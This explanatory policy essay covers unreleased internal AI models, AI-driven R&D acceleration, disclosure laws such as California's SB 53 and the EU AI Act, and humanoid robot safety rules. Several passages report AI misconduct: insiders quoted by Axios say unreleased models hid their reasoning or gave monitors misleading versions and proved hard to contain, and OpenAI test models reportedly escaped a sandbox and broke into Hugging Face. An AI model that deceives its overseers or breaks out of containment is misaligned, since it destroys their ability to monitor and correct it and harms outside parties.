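Proofs are unusually good evidence about a hidden model because outsiders can check them without using the model. They are weaker evidence of how much effort or human help was needed. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said its answer took the same approach that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing with AI tools from both companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him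 Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that some critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, an accusation the company strongly denies.

#### The status of the Riemann proof

On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean code. He said he had found the proof while working with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

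A computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, so the people checking the proof used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the library's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

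The proof also covers a wider version of the hypothesis, for functions named after the mathematician Dirichlet, but not every generalisation that mathematicians have proposed. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Formal checking has confirmed that the proof is correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand why it works.

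The model Alpöge used is less certain. He did not name the version, and Anthropic had made no public statement when International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* appeared. Axios later described the model as an unreleased "research" version. That is plausible, because Anthropic had said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved an older result related to the hypothesis. The company did not expect then that Claude's methods would lead to a proof. Three months later one of its employees had a proof, so even a developer with full access can misjudge what its models will soon achieve.

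Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. He said he had steered the work towards a promising approach. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He published five days later, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

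### How a hidden model speeds up work on its successor

A company can use AI models in its own research without having any customers for them. An AI agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and sort the results overnight. Models also generate training data for other models and help design the rewards used to train them. If this saves researchers time, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and then takes over more of the same work.

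The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, with AI writing over 80 per cent of it. Research speeds up by less than that because coding is only part of the work. If coding once took half of a project's time, and AI now does it eight times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the project needs 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the original time. It then finishes about 1.8 times as fast, and would finish only twice as fast if coding took no time at all.

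Readers discussed the same limit in the comments on an essay about Anthropic's code figures, which Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote in his own name. One wrote that easier coding let his team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. An eightfold rise in code suggests either that AI is also speeding up the other half of the work or that much of the extra code is worth less.

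#### Anthropic's figures

METR tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

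Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher number partly because it could include newer models that were still internal. The two estimates don't really conflict, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make an acceleration more likely but don't prove that the pace has changed again.

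METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to score, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices of method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to a summary on the website Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

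Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates for themselves. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speedups differ from the speedup of the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had found similar faults in an earlier Anthropic survey, including a small sample and the way the company framed its questions.

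Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

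A company's public and private accounts of its AI can differ substantially. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it said those models might already have crossed the threshold that the company had set as an early warning, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

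#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should track how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The measure, "log-perplexity", is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

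GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The model whose upgrade preceded the run of mathematical results scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model.

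This score leaves out everything a model learns after its main training run. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, though it was far more capable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

OpenAI attributes its rapid gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR gave AI most of the credit for the gains at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, but METR measured performance on finished tasks and OpenAI measured text prediction, so both accounts could be right. Neither account describes a model that builds its successor alone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

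### What insiders told Axios

Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their newest models could be released safely. Its sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

These people said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. They also said that some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several frontier-company employees felt that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

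The companies confirmed much less. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the main training run of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said that a finished model was too dangerous to release or that a model had deceived its monitors.

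METR's assessment and OpenAI's chart both support the claim that the companies have better models internally, but not that these models are "far more powerful", since nobody has published a figure for the difference. The claim about deception has weaker support. Pachocki only forecasts that models will become more aware of when they are being tested and that current auditing methods will become less effective. Mills's report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but it cannot show what most of their staff think. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they are a small fraction of the companies' thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

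One proposal in that dispute is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only particular products based on them, for example to scientists and businesses. The public would know that these models existed, but the companies would never release them.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has not released anything, so it has no release lag to measure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Gross left that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive.

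In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan, because it spared his company from daily market competition. He said he might change the plan, partly because he saw value in letting people experience powerful AI. The America First Policy Institute says that the company had still not released a model by mid-2026, and that the US government therefore has no visibility into its work. That is probably too strong, since officials can talk to the company in private, but they couldn't check what they heard against a released product.

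The formula for the value of a lag cannot fill this gap, because it assumes that a company's internal models keep pace with the public trend, and no one outside Safe Superintelligence can test whether its models do. Its finances allow only a rough guess. A frontier training run cost close to $1 billion in 2025, so the $3 billion the company had raised by then would have paid for about three, with nothing left for salaries or experiments. Anthropic spent more than twice that sum on computing and infrastructure in 2025 alone. Sutskever argues that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the difference in research is smaller than it looks. Safe Superintelligence would still need a much cheaper training method to match them on its budget, and it would have good reason to keep such a method secret.

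## When the law requires a company to report a model

A legal trigger is the event at which a legal duty begins. For a toy, it is usually the first sale, and for a brain implant, it is the first trial on a person. A company that uses an AI model only internally may never reach the trigger, in which case it can legally keep quiet about the model.

### Why duties usually begin at sale

Product law developed around goods that a factory designs, makes and then sells. Before the sale, a faulty prototype mainly endangers the factory's own staff, whom workplace law protects separately. A sale is also easy to date, and an inspector can buy the product in a shop and test it. Most goods change little after they are sold, so one assessment can remain valid for years.

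The European Union's AI Act follows this pattern. Most of its duties begin when a company places a system or model on the market, or puts a system into service. Kwon and Casper find that AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic rest on three assumptions taken from product law: that development ends before use begins, that the risks come from outside users, and that duties should start at market entry. None of these assumptions fits a model that helps build its successor. Such a model does useful work while engineers are still changing it, and it can damage a network even if it has no customers.

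The law requires earlier notice for some other dangerous technologies. American laboratories must register with the government before they possess certain pathogens, and a chemical company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new substance. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) compared AI with these fields and several others in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They also examined more than 20 AI laws and bills, and concluded that "deploy" could cover use inside a company in most of them. California and New York later passed laws that rule out this reading, because both define deployment as giving a model to a third party.

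California nearly chose the start of training as its trigger. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have a shutdown mechanism and a written safety protocol before they began training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

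### The US reporting rule of 2023

The US federal government used an early reporting trigger for a time. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

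Until the department wrote a technical definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand chips of the kind described earlier would take about 29 days to perform that many. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters and their locations.

For each model, a company had to report its current and planned training, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. This applied even to models the company kept internal, and the company was supposed to tell the government about a model before training began. The order did not require companies to get approval, so officials could not use it to stop a training run.

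By late January 2024 the White House had announced that the Commerce Department was using these powers. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and federal testing of new models has since been voluntary.

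### What California, New York and the European Union require now

States have partly filled the regulatory gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. California's SB 53 was the first, and New York's RAISE Act largely copies it.

SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, but also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions come from the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

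| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue line |
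| Does internal use count? | Yes, but only for confidential reports | Yes, but only for confidential reports | Unsettled |
| Regular duties | A public safety framework; a summary of internal-use risks every three months; a public report at release | The same, plus registration, renewed every two years | Notice of a model above the threshold within two weeks; a safety framework; a detailed model report at market entry |
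| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

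The safety framework in the table is a company's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice details how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

California's legislators considered making companies publish more about their internal models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

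A company may also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The office must restrict access to the summaries, and citizens cannot get them through a public records request. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries.

#### Which incidents a company must report

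An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow California's definition is. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally prevent this. The models escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and software. One of them was a pre-release model more capable than anything OpenAI had on sale. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules.

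SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. A company has to report two of them, a loss of control and the theft of model weights, only if someone dies or is injured. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused no harm on that scale.

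The fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to produce such deception. This exception is narrower than KQED suggests when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI designed its test to produce hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Whether the company had to report therefore depends on whether its models deceived it or merely exploited a flaw in its software, and SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques".

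The EU's Code would have given a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it applies to incidents both before and after a model's release. California still allowed 15 days in November 2026, when a panel appointed by Newsom recommended 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Three gaps in the rules

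A governance gap is a risk that a rule is meant to address but does not cover. Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU rules and a US Senate bill, and found three such gaps for models that companies use only internally.

#### Unclear scope

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could have hundreds of researchers use a model every day for months and still call this use testing.

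It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, and recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in daily use, because companies connect them to tools and other software.

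Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk, a risk the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind them, and Kwon and Casper themselves call the key boundaries untested.

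Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a company's general safety framework for an internal model, because the detailed model report is due only at market entry. But if recital 97 means the model legally counts as being on the market, that report should be due as well. Depending on which reading is right, the EU gets either much more information about such a model than California does or hardly any.

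#### Assessments fixed at one moment

Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further every day on its own code and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do things the assessment did not consider. SB 53 lets each large developer decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but those disclosures belong to the public report due at release. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to report even a large change before the next quarterly summary.

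AI models can improve a lot in the three months between summaries. If the length of task that a company's best internal model can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

The EU's Code is better in theory because it links new assessments to events such as an increase in computing power or access to more tools. But the provider still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model was safe. A company that judges fifty small changes one at a time may find none of them material, even if together they produce a very different system.

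#### Regulators' lack of information

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights "on request", but officials can use this power only if they know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but only when the model leaves their custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the duty to cooperate for years without anyone noticing.

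In New York, large developers must file a statement for the state's register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The register will show officials which companies to ask, but not what models each company has. California has no such register.

Companies can also largely decide what to put in a report. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. A summary can contain nothing false and still leave out the most important point. For example, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 left out the uncertainty in the private version.

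Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates the law, which also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and lets the Attorney General seek fines if they don't. But it assigns no independent body to check compliance.

So far outsiders have done some of the checking, but they depend on the model being released. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly SB 53, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group could compare OpenAI's commitments with what the company had published about the model, but would have had only the commitments if OpenAI had kept the model internal.

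### Nine months of use without a sale

A hypothetical company shows how the laws work together. It earned $2 billion in 2026 from its existing software. In January 2027 it begins training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 58 days on a hundred thousand chips. From April to December its staff use the model for their own AI research, and nobody else has access. The company is based in San Francisco, but people in its New York and Paris offices help develop the model and later use it.

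| 2027 | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training begins | The company becomes a large frontier developer and needs a public safety framework | It must have registered before its New York staff began work | If the Act applies, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| February and March: training continues and ends | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
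| April: internal use begins | It reviews its risk assessments, if the use is "extensive" | The same | If internal use counts as market entry, a detailed model report is due |
| May | Nothing new | Nothing new | A new assessment only if the company judges that the model has changed materially |
| June | First confidential summary | First confidential summary | As in May |
| July and August | Nothing new | Nothing new | As in May |
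| September | Second summary | Second summary | As in May |
| October and November | Nothing new | Nothing new | As in May |
| December | Third summary | Third summary | As in May |

Even the first entry for California is debatable. The company becomes a frontier developer when training starts, but its framework has to cover its "frontier models", which the law defines as models already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cautious company would publish the framework in January, but another might wait until training passed 10²⁶ operations in February.

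If all goes smoothly, two state offices will each have three summaries by the end of the year. The public will have a framework that need not mention the model. The US government may have nothing, because SB 53 allows California officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints with it but does not mention the internal-use summaries. Under Biden's order, federal officials would have known about the training run before it began. Under the quarterly rule that the Commerce Department proposed, they could have known by the autumn of 2026.

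The company could reduce its duties further by changing where its staff work on the model. If nobody in New York developed or used the model, the RAISE Act would not apply. Keeping it away from the Paris office would remove the main argument for applying the AI Act. Under California law, a company can also lend a model to another firm without having "deployed" it, if the primary purpose is to evaluate the model.

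#### The same company without revenue

If investors pay for everything and the company has no sales, it is still a frontier developer in California from January, but not a large one. It needs no safety framework and sends no summaries. It would have to publish a basic report if it released the model, but it never releases it. From January to December it files nothing unless a critical safety incident occurs.

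If a critical safety incident occurs, the company must report it within the same 15 days or 24 hours as a large developer. It also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause in SB 53 names only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a company of this kind. The Attorney General might still try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

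New York would not require the company to register or send summaries. The EU has no revenue threshold, so the company faces the same uncertainty there as before. Its fine could reach €15 million, because the maximum is the higher of that amount and three per cent of turnover, and the company has no turnover. Biden's order had no revenue threshold either.

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor way to identify them. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the training run in this example would cost about $280 million, more than any small firm can afford. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was far below the cutoff, so the company would not have counted as large at any time in 2024 if the law had existed then. Safe Superintelligence has billions from investors but sells nothing, so it would not count as large either, even if it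 had trained a model above the threshold.

Under the rule on affiliates, a start-up without revenue counts as large if its founder also controls a business with sales above $500 million. Money from investors who don't control the start-up doesn't count toward that threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" developers, which would include a company with billions of dollars in funding and no customers.

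### The case for late triggers

Reports take staff time, and many experiments never lead to a product. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that exempting smaller developers from duplicate state rules would help California keep its lead. It feared an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970s law it blamed for making housing much harder to build. It also argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit when inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors.

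Charnock and colleagues accept that some of the most useful tests are expensive and hard to run reliably. But developers already run them on the models they release, and the researchers suggest reporting the results for internal models at each major update or every 90 days. Concern for small firms is a weak objection at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to reach. The objection would be stronger if legislators lowered the threshold.

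OpenAI wants reporting requirements to apply earlier, at least for some purposes. Constantin reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Its request concerned serious incidents in which a model could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. A model used inside its developer for nine months without such an incident would still not appear in these reports.

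Trade secrets are a better reason for caution. News of a large training run can alert competitors months before a release. If a company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, others might feel they had to do the same. A state office that collects such reports also becomes a target for spies. Kwon and Casper answer that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators confidential information under legal protection. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only broad summaries, some of them after a delay, and send the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. As they admit, a company would still risk a regulator disliking what it read, but that possibility is one of the public's reasons to have the report.

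A sale is also a useful trigger for a reporting duty because everyone can see it. A duty that begins with training or internal use depends heavily on the company's honesty, and a dishonest company gains an advantage over those that comply. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency that starts at release misses the months when a model may be most useful to its owner and least visible to anyone else. Even if a company lied, an earlier duty would give investigators a report to compare with later evidence.

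The hardest objection to a reporting duty is that it could limit freedom to do research. Kwon and Casper concede that a broad duty could discourage legitimate experiments, while a narrow one would create loopholes. Researchers also can't fully assess a model before they have trained and used it, so if the law required a complete risk assessment in advance, they would have to guess. A short confidential notice avoids most of these problems because the company reports only facts it already has, such as how much computing power it plans to use and where the weights will be, and officials gain no power to refuse.

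American chemicals law requires manufacturers to give 90 days' notice before commercial production, but it lets laboratories make small quantities for research without notice, partly because a few grams under expert supervision are unlikely to harm anyone outside the laboratory. That reasoning suits a small experimental model on an isolated computer, but it is much harder to apply to OpenAI's test models, which broke into another company while they were also under expert supervision.

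## Robots and brain implants under different approval rules

The laws on frontier models barely apply to artificial bodies, the machines through which AI acts physically. These machines come under older rules for workplaces, consumer goods, radio equipment and medical devices. Those rules treat humanoid robots and brain implants very differently, even when the same kind of private investor funds both. A US company can put a humanoid to work in a factory without any authority having approved its safety, but it needs the FDA's permission before it first tests a brain implant in a person.

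### How a humanoid turns an instruction into movement

An ordinary factory robot repeats a programmed motion, while a general-purpose humanoid is shaped roughly like a person and is meant to do many different jobs. Figure AI, a California start-up, runs its humanoids on Helix, a "vision-language-action" model that turns pictures and words into movements.

In the version of Helix that Figure described in February 2025, a network with seven billion weights receives the robot's camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink." Seven to nine times a second, it condenses them into a list of numbers that represents the task in that scene. A second network, with 80 million weights, uses this list, the latest images and the joint positions to calculate where the fingers, wrists, torso and head should go next, 200 times a second.

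A motor controller then drives each joint towards its target. A common type sets the torque, or turning force, by the rule

torque = *K* × (target angle − actual angle) − *B* × speed of the joint.

*K* is the stiffness of the joint, and *B* is the damping that keeps the arm from overshooting. A high *K* makes the arm precise, but it also makes the arm push harder against a hand in its way.

Figure trained this version on about 500 hours of recordings of people controlling robots remotely, and the networks learned to reproduce the operators' movements. No engineer wrote rules for cups or sinks, so an inspector can't read the program to find out what the robot will do when the cup is hot or a child is standing at the sink.

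### Why its behaviour is hard to certify

Testing can only partly replace reading. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). That chance drops to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so *n* hours without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 3/*n*. The safety functions of industrial robots have typically had to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing alone, a company would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a hundred robots running day and night almost three and a half years. If the company then retrained the model, the old results might no longer apply.

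Robot makers usually avoid this problem by relying on a simple, separate circuit for safety instead of the complicated software. The circuit cuts the power when someone presses a button or crosses a light beam, and engineers can calculate how often it will fail from the known failure rates of its parts. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor.

A humanoid robot falls over without power. If its legs stayed rigid, a small lean would grow roughly in proportion to e^(*t*√(*g*/*h*)), where *t* is time, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. At a height of 0.9 metres, the lean would double about every 0.2 seconds. To stop safely, the robot has to crouch or take a step, so its complicated balance software must still be working and is therefore part of the safety system.

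### The rules a humanoid meets in the United States

No US authority has to approve the physical safety of a humanoid robot before a company uses or sells it, unless it is a medical device. Military purchases of robots, such as the humanoid that the start-up Foundation is developing, follow separate rules.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and isolating their power during repairs, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA or its state equivalent can inspect and fine employers, but often inspects only after a complaint or an accident. The closest thing to an approval requirement is in OSHA's electrical rules, which generally require equipment to be tested by a recognised private laboratory. Those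 tests mainly cover shocks and fire rather than injuries from a robot's movements.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve home robots in advance, but it can seek a recall, and companies must tell it about a dangerous defect within 24 hours of learning of it. An injured person can sue the manufacturer under state law for a defective design or an inadequate warning. This risk gives the company a reason to be careful, though a start-up with little cash has less to lose than a large manufacturer.

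Technical standards are voluntary in the United States, but customers ask for them and courts may treat them as evidence of reasonable care. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The standard limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person working beside it. In early 2026, an ISO committee was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall when they lose power, which ISO calls "industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability". It will cover workplaces but not homes, where Figure and several competitors want to sell.

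The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most humanoid robots before they go on sale, because its rules cover equipment that transmits by radio, including nearly any robot with Wi-Fi. Until 2026 this authorisation was a check on interference with other radio equipment, and it still doesn't cover collisions with people. Developers can test unauthorised prototypes on their own premises.

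### The rules in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Before a humanoid robot goes on sale, its manufacturer must assess the risks, reduce them by design, compile a technical file and sign a declaration that the machine meets the safety requirements. The same duties apply if the manufacturer puts a machine it has built into service for its own use. The AI Act leaves open whether a company can avoid its rules by keeping a model to itself.

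In most cases the manufacturer makes this assessment alone, and no official checks it first. An outside body must take part if a machine contains systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It is unclear how this applies to a humanoid. A company might argue that its model stops evolving once training ends, or that a simple circuit, not the model, ensures safety. The second argument is weak if the robot needs learned balance software to stop without falling on someone.

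The EU also makes it easier to sue. Under a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume that a product was defective if the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove. That could help someone injured by a robot whose behavior is hard to explain because its model has billions of weights.

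### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Most of what the public knows about injury risks inside a humanoid robot company comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued Figure in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

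The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) describes the complaint in detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the company's Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee. He also says staff stood near the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that the company dropped a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

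Gruendel also claims that, in the month a large funding round closed, Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had prepared for a presentation to two prospective investors. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reported that he believes this could have misled them. Investors had by then valued Figure at $39 billion. If he is right, even prospective investors, who could ask the company for almost anything, got a safety plan that it did not keep.

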